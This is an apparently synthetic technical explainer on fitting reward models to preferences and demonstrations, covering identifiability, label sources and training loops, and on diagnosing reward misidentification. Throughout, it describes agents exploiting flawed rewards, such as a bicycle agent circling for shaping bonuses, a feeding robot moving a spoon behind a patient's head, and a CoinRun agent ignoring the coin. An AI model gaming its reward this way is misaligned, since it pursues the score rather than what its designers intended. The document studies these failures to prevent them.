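# Learning reward models from preferences and trajectories, and diagnosing when they have learned the wrong reward

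## What a reward model is and when it counts as misidentified

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, by giving it a numerical reward for its behaviour and adjusting it to earn more. A reward model is a function that computes this reward, and engineers fit it to data instead of writing it by hand. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, but they can also be rankings or recordings of an expert at work. The fitted function then scores new behaviour without further help from the person, and the agent trains on those scores.

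A reward model can order unseen comparisons almost perfectly and still give its highest scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. This is called reward misidentification. Ordinary testing misses it, and often nobody notices until an agent has trained on the model and found that behaviour. Defining it requires some vocabulary and an account of how much can be learned about a reward from comparisons.

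### Why engineers learn rewards instead of writing them

When someone cycles to the station, the *state* is the situation at one moment, including the bicycle's position, speed and lean. An *action* is what the rider does next with the handlebars and pedals. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action; for an artificial agent, it is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is one whole ride, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A reward assigns a number to each step of the ride, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers. Many formulations multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t before summing, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

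*Regret* is the true return an agent loses by following a policy that is optimal for the learned reward instead of the true one. Suppose a rider only needs to arrive quickly, so the true reward is −1 per minute, and the best policy takes 12 minutes. If the learned reward instead gives a point for every metre of quiet road, and the policy that is optimal for it takes 20 minutes, the regret is 8.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text or a tool call, and a trajectory is the finished answer with all the steps that led to it.

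Writing a reward by hand is harder than it looks, even for riding a bicycle. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride one. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and illustrates the mistake with a simple numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward is now worth +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever, which makes the 100 for arriving irrelevant.

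For other tasks, nobody can write even a bad formula for what we want, such as the quality of a summary or the comfort of a patient whom a robot is feeding. But people can often still tell which of two attempts was better. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, add that comparisons are easier for people to give than demonstrations, which take expertise, or numerical grades, which take finer judgement.

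### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison yields only a label, "B is better than A", whereas a reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A:

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the returns of the two trajectories, each the sum of the rewards of its steps. Dividing top and bottom by exp r(B) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))), so only the difference between the returns matters. If the returns are equal, the person picks B half the time. If B leads by 1, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if B leads by 3, about 95 per cent. To fit the reward model, the engineer searches for the reward function that makes the labels people gave as probable as possible.

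The formula makes fairly strong assumptions about the person who judges. It assumes that their judgement depends only on a single sum for each trajectory. A ride with one terrifying moment and a ride that is mildly unpleasant throughout are therefore equivalent if their sums agree, and the formula does not fit a judge who gives extra weight to how the ride ended. It also treats everyone who supplied labels as one judge with one reward. Finally, it assumes that the judge errs often when two trajectories are close in value and hardly ever when they are far apart, and that nothing else about the pair affects the chance of a mistake. The formula has no term for the bias of someone who reliably overrates rides that look fast on video, so a model fitted to that person's labels will treat looking fast as part of what they want.

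*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each return in the formula by an additional number, β. The judge seldom errs when β is large and chooses almost at random when it is small. The formula depends only on the product of β and the return, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The version above sets β to 1, which amounts to choosing the units of reward.

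### What no amount of data can settle

Units are one example of a more general freedom. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is one of them: counting seconds instead of minutes does not change the best way to the station. The less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′ the quantity

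γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1) and a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the station, a step forward earns 3 extra and a step back loses 3. Going forward and then back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus, and riding the bicycle in circles earns no extra reward.

An agent gains the potential Φ(s) when it enters state s and loses it when it leaves, so the value of every action available in s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of change may produce a worse policy, unless one knows more about the environment. Two reward models can therefore assign different rewards to nearly every step and still train identical agents, which is why measures of the distance between rewards have to remove such differences first.

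How much of this freedom remains depends on the data. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that maps a reward to data, such as all the choices a judge with that reward would make. If two rewards produce the same data, no learner can tell them apart, however much data it collects. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*.

Skalse and colleagues call another relevant freedom in the reward S′-redistribution. Suppose the main road brings the cyclist to a green light half the time and to a red light the other half. One reward gives +1 for green and −1 for red, and another gives 0 for both. The main road's average reward is 0 under either, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. Based on their results, the table shows what remains undetermined with unlimited data. "Noisy" means that the judge or the expert errs in the way the formula assumes,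 with a known β.

| Data source | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the reward for steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping (with equal potential at every starting state); steps no run can reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping (with equal potential at every starting state), the scale of the reward, steps no run can reach, and possibly more | Not always |
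| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Potential shaping; S′-redistribution; steps no run can reach | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal where the expert goes, with still more freedom elsewhere | Yes, though not to rank the other policies |

A judge who sometimes errs tells the learner more than one who never does, because how often the judge picks the worse of two rides shows how much better the other one is. Without errors, the learner gets only the order of the rides, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a learner may know that the rider prefers a 10-minute ride to a 15-minute one, and a 15-minute ride to a 30-minute one. It still cannot tell whether to take a road that always takes 15 minutes or one that takes 10 or 30 with equal chance.

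The more favorable rows of the table may not apply to real judges. Skalse and colleagues point out that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair many times. Real judges don't make errors of exactly that form or compare every pair repeatedly.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies learning from demonstrations, where a reward is inferred from what an expert does. If the expert errs in the assumed way, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies as the true reward does, provided that the agent then works in the expert's environment. This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. For example, if the traffic light now turns green nine times in ten, the main road is worth 0.8 on average under the first reward but still 0 under the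 other, and the demonstrations gave no reason to choose between them. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change to how the environment responds, however small, and after any change of discount factor if actions have any effect on what happens next. The rewards that fit the demonstrations then include pairs as far apart as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often a real learner would choose a bad reward from that set. Comparisons avoid the problem in the traffic-light example because the judge sees which light the rider met.

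The learner must also guess how the expert's behaviour follows from the expert's reward, and the guess will be somewhat wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how such errors affect the inferred reward. A wrong β does no harm. But if the learner's assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the expert's, or its model of how the environment responds is slightly wrong, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to be much like the true one. People probably don't discount by a constant factor, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) concludes that inverse reinforcement learning does not adequately characterise the preferences of agents that discount in other ways.

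### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity about the reward is harmful only when rewards that fit the data would lead to different behaviour in the intended use. Differences in scale or potential shaping are harmless for an agent that will stay in one environment with one discount factor, because they lead to the same behaviour there.

The theorems assume that the learner has unlimited data on every possible trajectory. In practice the data is limited, so a reward model can fit it and still be wrong much more easily than the theorems suggest. Suppose every recorded ride starts west of the station, none overshoots it, and judges prefer the rides that end nearer to it. Closeness to the station and distance travelled east explain these preferences equally well. The two rewards rank every pair in the data the same way, as well as any unseen pair of rides of the same kind. But an agent trained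 on the eastward reward will reach the station and keep going. The two rewards have different optimal policies, and no rescaling or shaping turns one into the other. Tien and colleagues found almost the same problem with a simulated feeding robot. The learned reward tracked the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so it gave a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

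They define *reward misidentification* as the case where a learned reward has low error on held-out data, but an agent that optimises it by reinforcement learning performs poorly by the true reward. The low error matters because it rules out simpler explanations, such as too little data or a network too small to represent the labels. A reward model that fails on held-out comparisons is a bad fit, which the usual test will reveal.

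Tien and colleagues describe a few ways a model can get into this state. An input may be a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with the labels in the training data but doesn't influence the true reward. In the cycling data, the quick rides probably have fast pedalling, and an agent rewarded for fast pedalling can select the lowest gear and travel at walking pace. In other cases the input does influence the true reward, but the model has learned a relation that holds only in the region the data cover, as with travelling east. Finally, the model's input may lack something the judges care about, such as passing cars, so the model relies on whatever correlates with it.

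The definition sets no thresholds for "low" and "poor", and whether a reward model counts as misidentified depends on how hard the agent optimises, since a weak learner may never get past the station. The definition also assumes that somebody can compute the true reward. The experimenter can do this in a simulation, having written the reward, but nobody can do it for a language model that answers real questions, so the diagnosis there has to rest on indirect signs.

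### Failures that look the same from outside

An agent that behaves badly after training may be suffering from something else, and the remedies differ.

A badly hand-written reward, like the bonus that made the bicycle ride in circles, produces much the same behavior, but its mistake is in a formula that a person chose and can read. A misidentified reward is learned by a fitting procedure that worked as intended, on labels that may all have been correct, and its mistake is spread over the weights of a network. Correcting it generally means changing the data, the inputs or the fitting method.

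A policy can also behave badly because training failed, even if the learned reward is good. Reinforcement learning is unreliable, and an agent can get stuck long before it finds the behaviour that earns a high reward. Tien and colleagues separate the two cases with a check that needs only one additional policy, trained directly on the true reward. They use the learned reward to score both this policy and the one trained on the learned reward. If the policy that behaves badly scores higher, the learned reward is at fault. They found this in all three of their robot tasks. The opposite result is less conclusive. It shows that the optimiser missed a policy with a higher score, but a stronger optimiser might find one that scores higher still and behaves worse.

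*Goal misgeneralisation* is the easiest failure to confuse with misidentification, because correlated features cause both. The reward during training was right, but the policy learned to pursue something else that happened to coincide with it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards with skill, but it used that skill to move right, generally ignoring the coin and running on to the end of the level.

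More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports correct behaviour from an agent that trained only with the coin on the right, then kept learning in the altered levels without reward information.

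Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward that the agent trained on distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from misidentification. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets 0, which indicates goal misgeneralisation. The cyclist heading east of the station gets a high score that keeps rising, because the learned reward itself is wrong. The two faults can also occur together, and correcting the reward may not fix both. Tien and colleagues note that even with a perfect learned reward, spurious correlations during the agent's own training can still lead it to learn the wrong goal.

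## Choosing the trajectories and the labels

The eastward reward in the cycling example fitted the data because nobody had recorded a ride that overshot the station. A single comparison between such a ride and one that stopped in time would have ruled out that reward. Before fitting a reward model, engineers therefore limit what it can learn by choosing which trajectories to compare and who or what decides which is better.

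### Where the trajectories come from

Recordings of an expert mostly cover the states along a good route. A competent cyclist seldom lands in a ditch, for example, so recordings of one contain almost no evidence about ditches. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots a starting reward from one of three sources, then used preferences to correct it. On tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door, a starting reward inferred from 50 demonstrations did slightly worse than one written by a person or a language model. The researchers attribute this to incomplete demonstrations and distribution shift, which kept the robots close to the demonstrated trajectories.

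Comparisons need bad behaviour as well as good, and an agent that is still learning produces plenty of bad behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used runs from such agents for a method called T-REX. They trained simulated robots on the true reward, saved a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) after every 5 of the 500 training steps, and recorded one run from each copy. Then they discarded the better runs to test whether a reward fitted to poor behaviour would carry over to good behaviour. It often did, and in seven of eight Atari video games the agent trained on the learned reward beat the best run in the data. But in Pong, where the best recorded game was a 6-point loss, the learned reward ended up higher for long games that neither side clearly won or lost.

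Trajectories from checkpoints cover the states a learner passes through as it improves, including typical beginner's errors. They leave out play that is better than the last checkpoint's. They probably also leave out most of the states that only a wrong reward would favor, since training on the true reward does not push a learner toward them.

Another way to get runs of graded quality is to add random actions to a good policy. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) do this with D-REX, described in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They train a network to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, then run it, replacing its choice with a random action with probability ε at every step. For the simulated robots, they used 20 values of ε, evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1, and recorded five runs at each. Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot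 appeared in the last section, start instead from an expert trained on the true reward, and set ε to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. When they compared this method with using checkpoints, on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, adding noise worked as well or better.

Noisy runs cover the expert's route and small deviations from it, but they lack sustained wrong behaviour because random actions mostly cancel out. If a rider tosses a coin at each of ten crossings to decide whether to turn back or carry on east, the rider will carry on at all ten about once in a thousand rides. An agent that trains on the eastward reward will do so every time.

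Random behaviour is the easiest source of trajectories to collect, but it covers the least. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), who introduced the *B-Pref* benchmark for learning from preferences, note that an untrained agent reaches few states and does nothing coherent in them, so a judge can convey little by comparing its attempts. PEBBLE, one of the algorithms they test, therefore begins with a period in which the agent has no task and is rewarded for visiting as wide a range of states as possible.

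The remaining source is the agent training on the reward model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started with clips from an untrained policy and kept collecting comparisons from new runs as the policy improved, at a gradually falling rate. New runs show the judge the behaviour that the learned reward currently encourages, including behaviour nobody thought to record, but they can't show states the agent hasn't yet reached. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

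Adding fresh runs to the training data doesn't always produce a good policy. Tien and colleagues began with noisy expert data. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten runs of the current policy and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

### More pairs from the same runs

The number of comparisons in a preference dataset is a poor measure of its coverage, because n trajectories make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Tien and colleagues used every pair from sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about eight times as many trajectories, and only new trajectories can add new states. Most of the comparisons are also redundant. If the labels contain no errors, the 323 comparisons between neighbours in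 the ranking of 324 trajectories determine the other 52,003 labels.

Between the smallest and the largest dataset, the feeding robot's success rate rose from 6 to 60 per cent, but the reaching arm's rose only from 4 to 10 per cent and that of a robot that scratches a patient's itch from 0 to 1 per cent. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded 99, 83 and 97 per cent of the time, respectively. Even the gain in feeding may be due to the additional trajectories rather than the additional labelled pairs, since the numbers of both grew together. The test set could not reveal the gap between the learned and true rewards, because its 1,770 pairs came from 60 further trajectories generated in the same way as the training ones.

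In the cycling data, no comparison separates closeness to the station from distance travelled east, so the choice between them would be as open after 52,326 comparisons as after one. A calculation in the D-REX paper shows why that many might seem more than enough. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as these, and each comparison rules out all the weights that would rank the pair wrongly. If comparisons cut through the space of possible weights at random, each would remove about half of what remained, and seven would remove 99 per cent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons this way in practice.

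Cutting trajectories into fragments produces even more pairs. In the smallest T-REX robot datasets, nine runs of 1,000 steps became 5,000 pairs of 50-step fragments. The fragment from the better run always counted as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good run can contain a bad moment. For most of the Atari games, T-REX also required the fragment from the better run to start no earlier than the other one. This improved the results and encouraged rewards that rise with progress through the game. But with this rule, anything that changes with time, such as a clock on the screen, would also help predict the label.

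### Where the labels come from

Human labels can be cheap, but their accuracy varies. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and answered in 3 to 5 seconds. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36. In the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues asked six online workers about each pair of Atari runs, took the most common answer, and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or in "not sure". The remaining labels matched the true score in only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

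When the true reward is known, a program can label the comparisons by adding up the reward for each trajectory and choosing the one with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as the program's labels on most of their robot tasks. Human labels worked better on a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

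A program can produce labels even without a reward. D-REX labels the trajectory generated with less noise as better, and one version of T-REX does the same for the trajectory from the later checkpoint. In the D-REX tests, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. Even where it does, noise makes movement jerky, so smoothness predicts these labels whether or not the true reward depends on it. Tien and colleagues use noise only to generate trajectories and compute the labels from the true reward, which removes the wrong labels but leaves smoothness correlated with success.

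### A simulated teacher

Perfect labels are a poor stand-in for human ones, so Lee and colleagues wrote a program that labels pairs from the true reward with adjustable faults. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula from the last section:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(βR(B)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))), where R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a fragment with H steps. The *rationality constant* β has the same role as before, and a teacher with infinite β always picks the fragment with the higher R. The *myopic discount* γ reverses the usual discount by shrinking the early rewards and leaving the last one unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65 per cent of the weight, compared with 20 per cent when γ = 1.

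The program first checks whether both fragments have returns below a minimum, and if so gives no label. If the two returns are nearly equal, it declares a tie. Otherwise it samples a preference using the formula, then reverses it with probability ε, here the rate of accidental mistakes. The benchmark uses six teachers, one perfect and five that each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
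|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β unlimited, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the higher return |
| Random | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by how the clip ends |
| Skipping | Minimum return above 0 | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Margin for a draw above 0 | Treats near-ties as ties |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Picks the worse clip one time in ten |

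The effect of these settings depends on the task. With β = 1, the random teacher often mislabels pairs whose returns differ by about one unit, but almost never those that differ by ten. In one of the tests by Tien and colleagues, it mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. Their short-sighted teacher, with γ = 0.99, was also much less short-sighted than the benchmark's. *RIME* (2024), which reuses these teachers, bases the margin for a tie on the current policy's average return, so a difference in return that produces a preference early in training may count as a tie later.

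The skipping teacher makes no errors, but it leaves out every comparison between two bad clips, which removes the evidence about which failures are worse. Lee and colleagues found that this teacher gave better results than the perfect one on a difficult walking task, but Tien and colleagues found that it gave far worse results on their robot tasks.

### What synthetic labels hide

Synthetic labels make errors measurable because the true reward is available. Lee and colleagues can divide the true return of an agent that learned from preferences by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. They can also change one fault at a time and repeat the experiment ten times, which would be impractical with human judges.

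However, all six teachers compute their labels only from the true rewards in the two clips. The simulated errors concern timing, omission and chance. None of the teachers consistently favours something that the true reward ignores, as the judge in the last section did by overrating rides that looked fast. Lee and colleagues accept that perhaps no single teacher matches real people and suggest combining several, but a combination would still lack this kind of error.

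Synthetic labels can also contain information that no human judge has. Standard robot rewards penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks because a person watching a video can't see torques. Tien and colleagues kept it in the true reward for their reaching task, so their labels partly reflect something a viewer can't see.

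Human labels that differ from the official reward are sometimes useful. In the driving game Enduro, human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, although the game's score counts only cars passed. Christiano and colleagues report that the agent trained on these labels outperformed one trained on the score.

### Labels for language models and agents

Written answers usually have no true reward to compute, so the labels come from people or other language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating human labels as ground truth, because reasonable judges disagree and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) still takes human preference as the standard, and calls an AI judge biased when its probability of preferring one answer differs from people's. Collecting more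 AI labels doesn't reduce this bias. If 60 per cent of people prefer the shorter of two answers and the AI judge prefers it 40 per cent of the time, the estimate from a million AI labels will still be close to 40 per cent.

Large datasets now combine labels from people and language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs from public collections and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, people labelled a small "gold" set and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained the reward model on the silver set and used the gold set to choose its best version and find its mistakes. They then searched for new pairs that resembled those mistakes and had several language models label them, showing the models similar pairs that people had already judged. Eight rounds of this produced about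 a million pairs. In the second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs, nobody checked the labels by hand. Where the first-stage reward model was already confident in the existing label, that label was kept, so an error they shared could go unnoticed.

The gold labels are also only loosely "human". The annotators could consult search engines and language models, and for code they had a language model run the program, but the final judgement had to be their own.

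Liu and colleagues also measured how often various judges agree with human preferences. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024, agreed on 67.7 and 67.3 per cent of pairs. A Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 67.6 per cent, and one with 8 billion reached 70.6. A small model trained on AI labels made under human guidance can therefore predict human preferences about as well as a much larger general-purpose judge. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, because each human label in this benchmark is one person's vote, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). The figures also don't show whether the remaining disagreements are scattered or all lean the same way, which matters because an agent could exploit a consistent bias.

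Random label errors also do harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs in a dataset of human preferences and trained text reward models on the altered data. Swapping 16 per cent of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and swapping 33 per cent halved it in a larger one. When half the labels were swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, but longer answers still tended to score higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

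A language-model agent's trajectory includes its tool calls and their results, and can be long and tedious to judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of such trajectories with methods close to those of the robot experiments. About 70 per cent are ordinary runs by various models. 22 per cent are altered runs, including good runs in which small parts of the agent's text were changed but the tool calls were not. The remaining 8 per cent contain faults inserted by rule, such as a forgotten constraint or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Each run shows a plausible mistake, but none comes from an agent that has trained against a reward model and learned what that model overrates.

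Three language models that had not generated the runs scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the experimenters took the median. They reviewed large disagreements further and discarded whatever remained ambiguous. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the labels are reliable, but it shows only that the two people understood the question in much the same way. They could agree with each other just as well while both rejecting the language models' judgments.

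## Fitting the model to the data

A short program is enough to fit a reward model to preference pairs, and nearly the same program works for simulated robots and language models. Fitting one to demonstrations requires a different procedure, which relies on a stronger assumption about the person who gave them.

### One pair through the network

Tien and colleagues use a typical version. Their reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and random starting weights. For each labelled pair, the program feeds every step of both trajectories through the network, which outputs one number per step. It adds up the numbers for each trajectory and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that the judge prefers B. Then it computes the *cross-entropy loss*:

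loss = −log P(the trajectory that the judge preferred)

The loss is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as the model becomes confident and wrong.

Suppose the judge preferred B, and the network gives B a return of 2 and A a return of 1. The formula gives B a probability of 0.731, so the loss is 0.313. To reduce the loss, the program uses its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as B's lead over A grows. The gradient is the predicted probability minus 1, or −0.269, so a slightly larger lead would lower the loss. If the judge had preferred A, the loss would be 1.313 and the gradient +0.731. The unexpected label therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large here as the expected one.

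If each trajectory has ten steps and the program changes their rewards directly, by a tenth of the gradient, each step of B gains 0.0269 and each step of A loses the same amount. B's lead grows from 1 to about 1.54, and the predicted probability rises to 0.82. In reality, the program changes the network's weights. This also changes the rewards of similar steps in other trajectories, so the model learns to score behaviour that nobody has labelled.

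One pass through all the training pairs is an *epoch*. After each epoch, Tien and colleagues compute the loss on a separate validation set. They stop training when this loss has not fallen for 10 epochs, or after 100 epochs at most. Stopping early prevents the network from memorising individual pairs, but it does not rule out a reward that fits both the training and validation sets for the wrong reason, like the eastward one.

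Early stopping also limits how large the rewards grow. Once the model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards still lowers the training loss, which never reaches 0. With error-free labels, a large gap between two returns may therefore mean only that training ran for a long time. Tien and colleagues also use weight decay, which restrains this growth by shrinking the network's weights slightly at each update.

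### Which step earned the label

The gradient in the worked example is the same for all ten steps of B, because the loss depends only on the sum of their rewards. Suppose the preferred ride goes along a towpath, over a bridge and up a hill, and has a return of 2. The rewards for the three parts could be 2, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and 2, or 1, 5 and −4, and all of these fit the label equally well.

Other comparisons narrow this down, because the network must give the same step the same reward wherever it occurs. If another ride crosses the bridge without using the towpath, its label is evidence about the bridge but not the towpath. But if the two always appear together in the data, the labels can't show how much of the reward belongs to each. This is harmless as long as the agent also takes them together. An agent that can take them separately may ride back and forth over the bridge, collecting the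 bridge's reward each time.

Shorter clips divide the credit among fewer steps, but they are harder to judge. When Christiano and colleagues tried comparing single frames on their robot tasks, they found they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the judging time. For the robot tasks they chose 1.5 seconds, so one label still covered 15 to 60 steps.

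Rewarding the steps that lead up to success can also help. Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was positive for anything that usually comes before success, which gives a learner guidance earlier. This is useful while those steps lead to success, but it becomes an error when the agent finds a way to repeat them without succeeding.

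### Letting the agent supply the comparisons

Tien and colleagues fit their reward model once, before the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment and trains on the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent runs and shows them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels so far (in the Atari games, on the latest 3,000), and passes its new weights to the first process.

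For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. With 700 labeled comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

Unlike a single fit, the loop changes the reward while the agent is learning from it, which makes learning harder. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, since adding 5 to every step's reward changes no prediction. The scale can also drift as the model's predictions become more confident. Christiano and colleagues therefore *normalise* the rewards before the agent sees them, shifting them to an average of 0 and rescaling them to a fixed spread, so that the agent's learning algorithm can keep the same settings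 throughout. Normalising can't repair a wrong reward, because it doesn't change which steps are rewarded more than others.

They also train an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, with about 37 per cent of the data held out for validation. They normalise each model's output separately, so that none dominates just because of its scale, and give the agent the average. An error made by only one model then has a third of the effect.

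The program also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs to ask about. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three models disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In the cycling example, three models fitted to rides that all stop short of the station may all learn the eastward reward. They will then agree about a ride that overshoots, so the method can miss this error. The loop can also stall if the agent settles on one kind of behaviour too early, as Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) show in small test worlds in *DERAIL*.

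Another change limits the effect of mistaken labels. Under the plain formula, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has close to the largest effect a single label can have, so a few accidental errors on easy pairs can seriously distort the model. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, whatever the pair. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5 per cent, and a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect on it. The drawback is that a correct label also tends to have little effect when the model is confident and wrong.

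### Ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues' T-REX, which learned Atari games from poor play, applies the same loss to pairs of fragments from ranked runs. The reward depends only on observations of the state, so the method works from recordings that don't include the demonstrator's actions. Fitting the reward also needs no access to the environment, since it amounts to binary classification of the pairs.

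The method assumes little about the demonstrator's skill. Every run can be bad, as long as the ranking is roughly right. But it does assume that whatever separates the bad runs from the less bad ones also separates good runs from better ones. When this assumption holds, the agent can do much better than the demonstrator, and Brown and colleagues often got more than twice the score of the best demonstration. The eastward reward is an example of the assumption failing.

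For the robots, the reward was the average of five networks plus the standard hand-written penalty for large torques. It was therefore only partly learned, but the learned part was essential, because the penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

### Demonstrations without a ranking

When the data are simply recordings of someone doing the task, there is no losing trajectory to compare them with. A reward of 0 everywhere would make any recording optimal, so the learner needs a further assumption to rule it out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the usual one while modelling the routes of real drivers, whose behaviour was noisy and imperfect. They assume that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its return:

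P(τ) = exp R(τ) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory and Z is the sum of exp R over all possible trajectories. With only two possible trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In effect, each demonstration is the winner of a comparison against everything else the demonstrator could have done.

In the original method, the return is a weighted sum of features, such as distance or kilometres of quiet road. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the gradient of the log-likelihood as the demonstrator's average features minus the average features that the current reward predicts. Suppose a cyclist can take a route with 3 km of quiet road or one with 1 km, and takes the quieter route on 8 days out of 10, for an average of 2.6 km. With a weight of 0 on quiet road, the model predicts an even split and an average of 2 km, so the gradient is 0.6 and the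 weight goes up. At a weight of about 0.69, the model predicts the quieter route 80 per cent of the time, the averages match and the fitting stops.

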